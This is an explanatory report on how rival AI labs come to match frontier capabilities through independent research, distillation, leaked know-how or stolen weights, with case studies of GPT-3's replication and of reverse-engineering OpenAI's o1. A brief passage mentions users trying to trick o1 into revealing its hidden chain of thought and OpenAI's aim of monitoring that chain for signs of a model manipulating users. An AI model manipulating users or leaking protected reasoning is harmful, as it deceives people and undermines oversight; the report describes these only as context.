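# Can rival labs reproduce a frontier AI capability on their own? Secrecy, distillation and stolen weights

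## What a lab can keep secret, and how a rival can come to have it

A frontier AI capability is something that the most capable AI models of their time can do and earlier models could not, such as proving a hard theorem or completing a large software project without help. One company usually develops it first, and others often follow within months. Outsiders then argue over whether the followers got it through research, copying or theft. The answer matters to anyone deciding what to protect, because security against theft doesn't stop a competitor from working out the method independently.

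Suppose a lab has trained a model that finds flaws in software better than any other model. To get the same capability, a rival might need only a copy of one file. It might instead need a method, along with the computers and engineers to carry it out, or it might need only the news that such a model exists. The way a lab makes a model explains why all three are possible.

### How a lab makes a model

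A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and anyone with the file of weights and enough computers can run the model. Training is the search for good weights. It begins with pretraining, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

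Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Labs use this method to make reasoning models, which write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model on the market.

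Few developers publish their whole training process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is an exception. It documents six models and nearly everything that went into them. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. It then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, including ones for search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and trained the merged model on demonstrations. Everything after the first two stages took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning.

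The finished weights of that model fill 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The material behind the six models is much larger and more scattered: 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the records of 58 training runs. A thief can take the model by copying its weights, but a rival that wants to make such models itself needs much of this other material, or its own equivalent.

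### What there is to hide

The weights are the easiest thing for a lab to keep secret. It can sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's question and returns the model's answer, while the weights stay on the lab's servers.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well, are much harder to contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the same training recipe can exist in code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it. Some secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others, which can be among the most valuable, take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the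 design behind nearly all current language models.

Labs also disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. They disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the questions and the set of companies, but scores also fell for most of the companies included in both years. Developers that publish a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), averaged only 30.

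A lab has to show customers the outputs they pay for, but it can withhold others, such as a model's chain of thought. Google at first let users of its Gemini models read the chain of thought, then quickly hid it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that Google probably did this because it feared competitors would train on it.

That leaves the fact that the thing works, which any demonstration reveals, whether it is a release, a benchmark score or a sample of output. Demonstrations vary in how much else they reveal. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

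### Five routes to the same capability

A rival may discover the capability independently, without the leader's help and without knowing that the leader has succeeded. Cottier, in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, uses the term "multiple discovery" for two groups reaching the same result separately, probably in part because both build on the same earlier work. The rival must supply all the computing power, data and engineers, and must run the experiments that fail as well as those that succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. A rival that succeeds this way understands what it has built and can make further progress alone. Security measures and confidentiality agreements can't prevent independent discovery, which limits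 how much any secret is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues speak of a secret's shelf life, which can be weeks or years.

A rival that has seen a capability demonstrated knows that it can be achieved, so its managers can commit people and computers to reproducing it with less fear of wasting them. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months using limited public information. The rival still has to find a method and pay for it. Even a lab that understood the method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. The rival ends up with its own recipe, which it can build on as freely as a lab that made the discovery unprompted.

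Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The word comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. API customers do not normally see those probabilities, as Interconnects notes, so a rival today collects the teacher's text and trains its own model to predict it. The rival gets many examples of good work, but not the teacher's weights or the method that produced them. It still needs a pretrained model, computing power for further training, and some research skill, since outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold.

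Sources differ on how far distillation can take a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, argues that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher. Lambert agrees that a rival is unlikely to pass the leader this way, but he recalls that Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model from the US company Anthropic, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from versions of Opus. The two views are compatible if distillation is only one part of training. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs attempts that the student generates itself, which a teacher's answers cannot replace. A rival with the computers and software for that training can start with distillation and improve from there, while one without them will probably stay close behind the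 model it copies.

People and documents carry the recipe, or parts of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that frontier developers had stopped sharing even basic details, and that efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Some of what they bring is lawful skill and experience, and some is copied files. Either way, the recipient gets no working model and needs chips, data and engineers to use the recipe. To an organisation that has these, the recipe may be worth more than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company that had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, before anyone published it. The method would have improved every later model the company built. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the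 computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that acquired a year of progress at once could reach the same level with roughly a third of the computing power.

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately, and can run it or train it further for new purposes without doing any research. The thief still has to pay for the computers, which can be expensive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which the cost of training stays level while the computing power used to run models grows a hundredfold. In that case, a thief who used the stolen model as widely as a leading company does would spend much more on running it than the theft had saved in training.

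Stolen weights also reveal little about how to make the next model. According to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, they show the architecture and not much else about the lab's research, unless the lab trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief could get the secrets by asking the model. The stolen model is an excellent teacher, though, because the thief can read its full output probabilities. That makes distillation in the 2015 sense possible, and the lab can't stop it by closing an account.

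In practice, a follower may use several of these routes at once. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that other factors matter at least as much. These include the inventiveness of Chinese scientists and the vulnerability of US companies to hackers and insiders.

### Score, capability and recipe

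When people report that a rival lab has "matched" a model, they may mean that the lab's own model has the same benchmark score, that it is as good in actual use, or that the lab knows how the leader built the original. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how misleading a single score can be. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it ranked first in front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, it scored only about 39 percent, far behind the leaders. British and US government evaluators also found it well behind leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models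 by a wide margin*. That finding is less precise than it sounds because NIST, the US standards agency, based its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Distillation could produce a gap of this kind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let ε be the chance that a student departs from what its teacher would have done at any one step, and assume that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is then

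1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of departing from its teacher's path at each step, its chance of departing at least once is about 10 percent in a 10-step task and 63 percent in a 100-step task. The student can still finish the task if it recovers, but the teacher's transcripts mostly show the teacher's own path and hold few examples of recovering from mistakes that only the student makes. A student could therefore come close to its teacher on short test questions and still fail at long jobs. This is a model of what might happen, and it does not establish that Moonshot distilled K3 from another model. The company has neither confirmed nor denied training on such data.

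Knowing the recipe for a model is separate from having the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its full capability but may not know how to make another. An engineer who has left a leading lab may know the recipe but have no computers to try it on.

### Lag, and what would have happened anyway

Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it at 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall in early December 2026. That count starts from the release of the first closed model with an equal score, though labs may have had models that good in private before then. Lag also depends on the skill. On hacking and related security tasks, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind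 on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI).

A short lag between a lab and its rival does not show how the rival got the capability. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a US think tank's report on alleged copying by Chinese firms, concedes that benchmark data alone cannot separate a country's own progress from gains by distillation. The importance of any route depends on how much later the rival would have reached the capability without it.

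*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) writes the same idea as an equation. In simplified form, with F for the leader's level, F_B for the follower's and R for what the follower's own research adds each month, the follower's monthly progress is

R + δ × (F − F_B)

Here δ is the share of the gap that knowledge from the leader closes each month. Setting δ to zero shows how a follower would progress on its own. The second term shrinks as the follower catches up and reaches zero when it draws level, so in this model a follower can overtake the leader only through its own research. The equation treats leakage as a steady flow, which fits gossip and job changes better than the theft of weights, which closes the gap in a day.

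In a hypothetical case, Lab A finishes a new model in January. Lab B, working alone and knowing nothing about A's model, would match it in October, nine months later. If A shows the model to the public in January, B redirects its researchers and matches the model in July, after six months. If B steals the weights on the day A finishes, the lag is zero.

The demonstration therefore saves B three months. The theft saves B nine months if A had kept the model's existence secret, but only six if A had already shown it, because B would then have had its own version in July. Guarding the weights of a model A has already shown therefore delays B by six months at most. Keeping the model's existence secret as well would delay B by another three, but A would have nothing to sell. If A releases a better model in April, a B that has relied on the stolen weights is behind again, and has spent three months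 learning little about how to build the next one.

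## GPT-3: how long copying took when the method was public

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The company published a detailed account of how it had built the model but kept the weights private, so anyone who wanted their own version had to train one. The time this took other organisations is a baseline for later cases, in which the leading lab also kept its method secret.

### What OpenAI published

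*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. That was ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. GPT-3's most striking ability was few-shot learning, which meant it could often do a task after reading a few examples in its input, without further training. It correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, this way. The best earlier system scored 68 percent, even though it had been trained for such questions and could search documents for the answers.

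An engineer could learn most of the recipe from the paper. OpenAI reused the architecture of its previous model, GPT-2, with one change to the attention mechanism. The paper lists the number of layers and their width, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between steps). It also gives the mix of training text, 60 percent of which came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the total amount, 300 billion tokens. OpenAI did not release the training code or the text, and it described two of its datasets only as collections of books from the internet.

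With these figures a reader can work out the computing power. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so GPT-3 took about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23

### Who matched GPT-3, and when

For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 tracing how other organisations came to have models similar to GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all its parameters for every prediction, had learned by predicting text, and had taken at least 10^23 operations to train. These criteria cover only a model's type and scale, so a model could meet them without being as good as GPT-3.

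Thirteen models, including GPT-3, had passed by September 2022. Two came from DeepMind (Gopher and Chinchilla), two from Google (LaMDA-PT and PaLM), and one each from Meta, Microsoft with NVIDIA, the South Korean company Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu, and Tsinghua University. The remaining model was BLOOM, from BigScience, an open research project that the company Hugging Face started.

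Cottier set a stricter test for a replication, under which the new model had to have the same architecture as GPT-3, be trained from scratch, and score within 2 percent of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. He knew of only two groups that had explicitly tried. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Meta met his test with OPT-175B.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did. Measured from that earlier date, Gopher was about 11 months behind. DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher, so for most of 2021 outsiders would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

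DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they learned from GPT-3 how useful such a model would be and how predictable the gains from making language models larger were. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, though, and the Gopher paper's last author told Cottier that GPT-3 gave that work an added push. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, apparently because it had paid less attention to scale.

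For everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by the skill to use it. Cottier estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Money and skill could partly make up for each other. A team with $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware like those of the top three to seven labs. With $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs and less efficient training, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Cottier warns that his estimates often span a factor of ten and that he generalised from a few cases.

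The published settings helped only modestly. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of them saved about 8 percent of the total computing cost. The settings shortened EleutherAI's project by perhaps a month. The lack of ready-made training software delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers and money, by only about two weeks.

### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta tried to copy GPT-3 as closely as it could. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that they largely followed OpenAI's published settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. The costs and team sizes below are Cottier's estimates. Those for GPT-3 are especially uncertain; its final training run could have cost from $5 million to $33 million.

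| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Chips | Nvidia V100 | 992 Nvidia A100 |
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost with experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
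| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent little of the 23 months building the model. Susan Zhang, one of the project's engineers, said in a talk that Meta had given five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months, according to notes by Teague (2022) in *Has It Trained Yet?*. The final training run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a summary of the company's published records. The work therefore began around October 2021, some 16 months after OpenAI's paper, and Meta released the model about four months after training ended.

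Waiting made GPT-3 cheaper and easier to reproduce. The A100 chip could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used, and by 2021 Nvidia had published software for splitting a large model across many chips. A company that started in June 2020 would have paid more and written more of its own tools. The 23 months are a poor guide to how fast Meta could have moved if it had treated GPT-3 as urgent.

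Zhang's team had three months and calculated that it needed 33 days of uninterrupted training, which left about two months to prepare. In the first month it made about ten false starts. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, which draw on the team's 114-page logbook, some of those runs were worthless because of a bug in the code that divided the model among the chips. The eleventh run was the first attempt at full scale, and the team abandoned it for a twelfth with different settings. The engineers were also under pressure to keep the chips busy, because leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook.

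Chips and servers kept failing. Zhang and colleagues report restarting training manually at least 35 times in two months and taking more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that the software restarted it automatically at least 70 more times. For each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. The computers were training only about 52 to 59 percent of the time.

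The training itself also went wrong. Several times the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, shot up when it should have been falling. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. It chose checkpoints using two warning signs. One was the size of the signals in the network's last layer. The other was a scaling factor that kept very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and which tended to collapse when the loss rose. The engineers also tried a simpler training algorithm mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

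How closely OPT-175B matched GPT-3 is debatable. Zhang and colleagues found that it performed about as well on 10 of 16 standard language tasks, and that its average was similar when it was given no examples. Its average fell behind when it was given one or a few examples, and few-shot learning was what had made GPT-3 remarkable. Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2 percent less accurate across 14 benchmarks, just inside his limit. He had chosen that limit partly because Meta's paper called the two models comparable, so his test was not fully independent of the claim he was testing.

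People who used OPT-175B complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. After hearing this, Cottier wrote that if he were starting the study again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, neither of the two explicit attempts had reproduced GPT-3 after two years, although DeepMind had built a better model using its own approach well before then.

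### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing a job and can't get from written instructions. A cook may know from the look of a sauce when to take it off the heat, which the instruction "simmer for ten minutes" won't teach. For people training a large model, tacit knowledge includes knowing which rises in the loss will pass, which will ruin the run, and how far back to restart training to repair the damage.

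Meta's engineers had to make such choices without much evidence. Teague records that they had no formal process for systematic experiments and settled most questions by debate. In a summary of a later talk (Fu 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*), Zhang says the experiments may look "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice. Smaller models were an unreliable guide because many of the problems were hard to reproduce at lower scale. A 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the full-sized one.

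A longer paper from OpenAI would not have solved all of these problems. Zhang's team was surprised to find that the best settings seemed to differ between A100 and V100 chips, so even a perfect record of OpenAI's run would have needed adapting. The team had also overlooked bfloat16, a number format that can represent much smaller values than the one it used. When Zhang mentioned this, someone in the audience said the team's format was known to cause instability. A colleague with that experience might have saved the team some restarts.

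Some experience can also be written down. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the company released the logbook to make it easier for other researchers to build on its work. Meta also gave researchers access to the weights on request, for noncommercial use. The logbook shows which fixes the team tried and why, which is more than most papers offer. Its readers would still have to recognise the same problems on different machines.

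Because OpenAI had published its method, the delays in this case measure how long others took to decide to build a GPT-3, find the money and chips, and learn to run the training. They don't measure how long OpenAI could have kept the method secret. Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have built an equally capable model or done the research on scale behind GPT-3 about six months later, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was plausible.

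### What has changed since

The largest training runs now use far more computing power than GPT-3's did. Horace He, in *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, gives 4 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That is about 130 times as many as GPT-3 took. Systems with more chips also break down more often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a system of 16,384 chips has a failure every three hours on average, and one of a million chips every three minutes. It concludes that labs can still keep scaling up because they can save checkpoints and recover fast enough.

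The skills have also spread. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lesson from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It teaches checkpointing, automatic restarts and other practices the laboratory learned from its own runs. Meta's engineers had to work out much of this under pressure in 2021.

In 2022 Cottier was 85 percent confident that no university, government laboratory, very small company or independent group had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model without a larger company's help. By 2026 the university team behind K2-Horizon had pretrained a model on about 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3. We can't infer from one model how many teams could do the same, but projects on GPT-3's scale are no longer limited to a few rich companies. Matching the current frontier is harder because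 it takes much more computing power and the leading labs no longer publish their methods as OpenAI did in 2020.

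## OpenAI's o1: what its release told competitors

OpenAI published a detailed account of how it built GPT-3, and the quickest follower still took seven months. It published no such account when it announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. Competitors had to work from a blog post, eight samples of the model's reasoning, a few remarks by OpenAI staff and access to an early version of the model. Several had reasoning models of their own within months. Researchers disagree about how much the release helped them, because OpenAI's disclosures suggested a method without identifying it.

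### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI described o1's training method most clearly in only a few lines of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the blog post that announced the model. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to make good use of its chain of thought. It called this training "highly data-efficient" but didn't explain whether it was measuring data in questions, tokens or human-written labels.

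OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power the model used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the computing power by the same factor, and OpenAI left out the actual amounts. Even so, a rival's managers could see that the method kept working as OpenAI used more computing power. GPT-3 had already provided similar evidence for making models larger.

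The post compared o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1. These are the results when each model had one attempt at each question, along with its rating in simulated programming contests:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
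| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI also reported that human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but can't check an essay in the same way. This pattern was therefore a hint that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on problems with checkable answers.

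Other details suggested a more complicated system. When o1 answered each AIME question 1,000 times and a learned scoring function picked the best answer, it got 93 percent right. For a programming olympiad, OpenAI trained o1 further, had it write many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50 of them. Choosing the 50 with the help of a scoring function earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for choosing at random. These were extra procedures for particular tests, but a reader could easily suspect that o1 itself used something similar.

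Customers could use o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, from the first day. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, noted that the API was at first open only to customers who had already spent $1,000 on it. That was no obstacle to a rival lab. OpenAI advised customers to allow about 25,000 tokens for the hidden chain of thought and charged for those used, so customers could tell roughly how much reasoning a question required. Competitors could also test the model on their own hardest problems instead of relying on results OpenAI had selected.

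OpenAI's researchers revealed a little more in interviews and videos. The *o1 tutorial*, a set of slides from a 2024 talk by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, quotes one of them on the moment the team saw that the approach could scale. The team found that reinforcement learning on chains of thought the model wrote itself could work better than the more obvious method of training it to imitate thoughts written out by people. This was useful information for any rival about to hire hundreds of mathematicians to write solutions.

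### What it withheld

OpenAI didn't disclose o1's size, the problems it trained on, the learning algorithm or the method for scoring its attempts. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, the o1 announcement didn't include enough information to work out the computing power used for the whole training run.

OpenAI also hid every chain of thought except the eight samples, and showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary instead. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model, but it explained only the last at length. It hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. That would work only if the model could write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users a chain without such training.

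Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning it had paid to develop. According to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published the same month, OpenAI sent cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to trick the model into revealing its chain of thought.

### The cipher puzzle

One of the eight samples is a puzzle in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and the model has to decode a second, longer message. OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), a Swedish version of the announcement, includes GPT-4o's attempt. GPT-4o split the message into words, got no further and asked the user for the rules.

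The chain of thought from o1-preview, which OpenAI published in full, begins by counting letters. Each coded word turns out to be twice as long as the real one. The model tries keeping every other letter, which produces nonsense, and then supposes that each pair of coded letters stands for one real letter. The first pair, "oy", must then stand for T. Numbering the alphabet from 1 to 26 makes o 15, y 25 and T 20. The model adds 15 and 25 and gets 40, which is too large. It subtracts them and gets 10. It takes the remainder of 40 after division by 26 and gets 14, which is N. After several more guesses it tries the average:

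(15 + 25) / 2 = 20

This gives T. The model confirms that the rule works on the rest of the example and starts decoding the message. At the last word, it miscounts 20 letters as 22, so it looks for eleven pairs but keeps finding ten. It goes over the letters several times before it numbers them one by one, gets 20 and carries on. The decoded message is "There are three R's in strawberry".

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed these samples in *O1 Replication Journey*. They counted 8,915 tokens in the cipher chain, including 21 uses of "Alternatively" and 13 of "Wait". The eight chains ranged from 510 tokens for a question about safety to 18,751 for a mathematics problem, and harder problems generally had longer chains.

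The chain is a single continuous text with the failed ideas left in. The model backtracks and corrects its miscount by adding new text after the old. An ordinary language model, which produces one token after another and never deletes any, could write such a text if it had been trained to keep checking and trying again. A specialist could therefore infer that a rival didn't necessarily need a new kind of network, though it did need one that could handle very long texts.

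The sample revealed much less about how the model was trained. OpenAI might have rewarded the model only for reaching the right answer, or for each correct step. It might have started with examples written by people, or run a search through many possible solutions and turned the results into continuous text for the model to imitate. Any of these methods could produce a similar chain. OpenAI had also chosen the samples, so nobody outside the company could tell how typical they were.

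### Competing explanations in autumn 2024

Many outsiders first suspected that o1 used some kind of search. In a tree search, a program explores several possible next steps, then several continuations of each, and so on, keeping the most promising branches. This had worked very well for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It is harder to apply to reasoning in words, partly because the tree grows so fast. With three options at each of ten steps, the last level alone has 3^10 = 59,049 branches, so the program needs a way to detect bad steps early.

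A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Suppose a model goes wrong at the ninth step of a ten-step calculation. If the training rewards only correct final answers, the whole attempt scores zero, including the eight good steps. A process reward model can give credit for those eight and mark the ninth as the error, which gives the model much more precise feedback. The drawback is that developers must first build a reliable way to score individual steps. OpenAI had already published well-known research on process reward models, so they were an obvious guess for how o1 was trained.

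The simplest explanation for o1 was reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone. A program scores only whether the model's final answer is correct. Nobody teaches the model to say "wait" or to check its work, but the training reinforces checking if it leads to more correct answers.

Nathan Lambert's changing views show how hard it was to choose between these explanations. In September, he proposed in Interconnects that o1 wrote several candidates for each step and scored them before continuing, and that it had been trained with process rewards. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, which seemed too much for a model that was probably no larger than GPT-4o, unless it was doing hidden work. Earlier language models also tended to stick to their mistakes, so he doubted that ordinary text generation would produce such flexible reasoning. OpenAI had told developers that o1 was one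 model and not a system, but he suspected that it was more than a single model.

Others reached related conclusions just as quickly. *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* (2024), a long Chinese analysis of 23 September, reasoned from the announcement and the cipher example to self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as game-playing programs do. It argued that imitating examples token by token would no longer be enough. That ruled out the easiest way of copying o1, but a rival still had to decide what to reward and whether to use search.

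By December Lambert had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that OpenAI's publicity had led people to expect a search, and explained how the company could have made o1 without tree search or a reward for every step. OpenAI could have produced its graph of accuracy against answering time by letting the model answer each question many times, sorting the answers by length and calculating the accuracy for each length. The graph had seemed to require a search that OpenAI could turn up or down. Lambert's own team had also seen a model start to write things like "wait, let me check that" after a long period of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He still thought OpenAI might use other language models to find errors in failed attempts and suggest a better next step.

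In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that the simple approach could work. A rival could therefore have reached a similar result without solving the harder problems of searching and scoring steps, though R1 didn't prove that OpenAI had used the simple approach.

### The first replication report

Qin and colleagues, mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started work the day OpenAI announced o1 and published their first report less than four weeks later. They did not expect to equal o1, and presented the report as a record of what they had tried, including the failures. It shows how a capable academic group interpreted OpenAI's clues.

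After studying the eight samples, Qin and colleagues decided they needed training examples that included wrong turns and recoveries. They called learning from these "journey learning", as opposed to "shortcut learning" from correct solutions alone. They explored four ways of producing them. The first was a tree search with a score for every step. The second let a model choose at each point whether to continue, reflect or go back. The third had one model solve a problem while another criticised its attempt, and the fourth had people write down all their thinking, including mistakes.

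The tree search became the team's main approach. A small math model proposed several next steps, and a judge model discarded the bad ones to keep the tree manageable. The best judge the team found was OpenAI's own o1-mini. A program then walked through the finished tree, taking some wrong branches before returning to the correct path, and recorded every step. These drafts made poor training material until GPT-4o rewrote them to read more naturally.

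The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 327 of these examples and compared it with the same model trained only on the correct paths. On 500 problems from the MATH test, training on the wrong turns as well raised the score from 38.6 to 47.0 percent, and from 34.8 to 42.8 percent with a different starting version of the model. A further round of training that taught the model to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones added at most 1.2 points.

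Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial component of o1's technology. Their experiment supports a smaller claim, that examples with mistakes and corrections can help a small model more than polished solutions do. Even that comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o had rewritten the long examples and may have improved them in other ways. The team also conceded that it lacked the evidence to verify its explanation of o1. Its model scored far below o1's 94.8 percent on MATH, but o1 presumably had a much stronger base model, so the gap is weak evidence about which training method was right.

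In November, the group turned to distillation from OpenAI's models in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), as a cheaper and more reliable source of long reasoning. Other researchers kept to the more elaborate ideas. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1 proposed in December, still treated search and reward design as central.

### How much time a clue can save

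A simple calculation shows why partial information matters. Suppose that a lab has a list of eight possible methods, exactly one of which works. It has no idea which, so it tries them in random order, and each attempt takes two months. The right method is equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the expected number of attempts is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 8 = 4.5

Suppose a lab has eight equally likely methods to try, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. Finding the right one among n methods takes an average of (n + 1) / 2 attempts, so the lab can expect to make 4.5 attempts and spend nine months. If a competitor's announcement rules out six of the methods, the average falls to 1.5 attempts, or three months. The announcement saves the lab an expected six months without revealing which of the two remaining methods works.

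A misleading clue can instead slow a lab down. If the announcement makes the six elaborate methods look attractive, but one of the two simple methods is the one that works, the lab may try all six elaborate ones first. It then succeeds on the seventh or eighth attempt, after an average of 15 months. Lambert's account of autumn 2024 resembles this case more than the one with a helpful clue, though he reconsidered after only three months.

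A large company with enough computers and engineers can also try all eight methods at once and finish in two months, with or without clues. For such a company, the clues save money more than time. They matter most to labs that have already decided to look for the method but have only one team and one set of chips.

### Whether the release gave the method away

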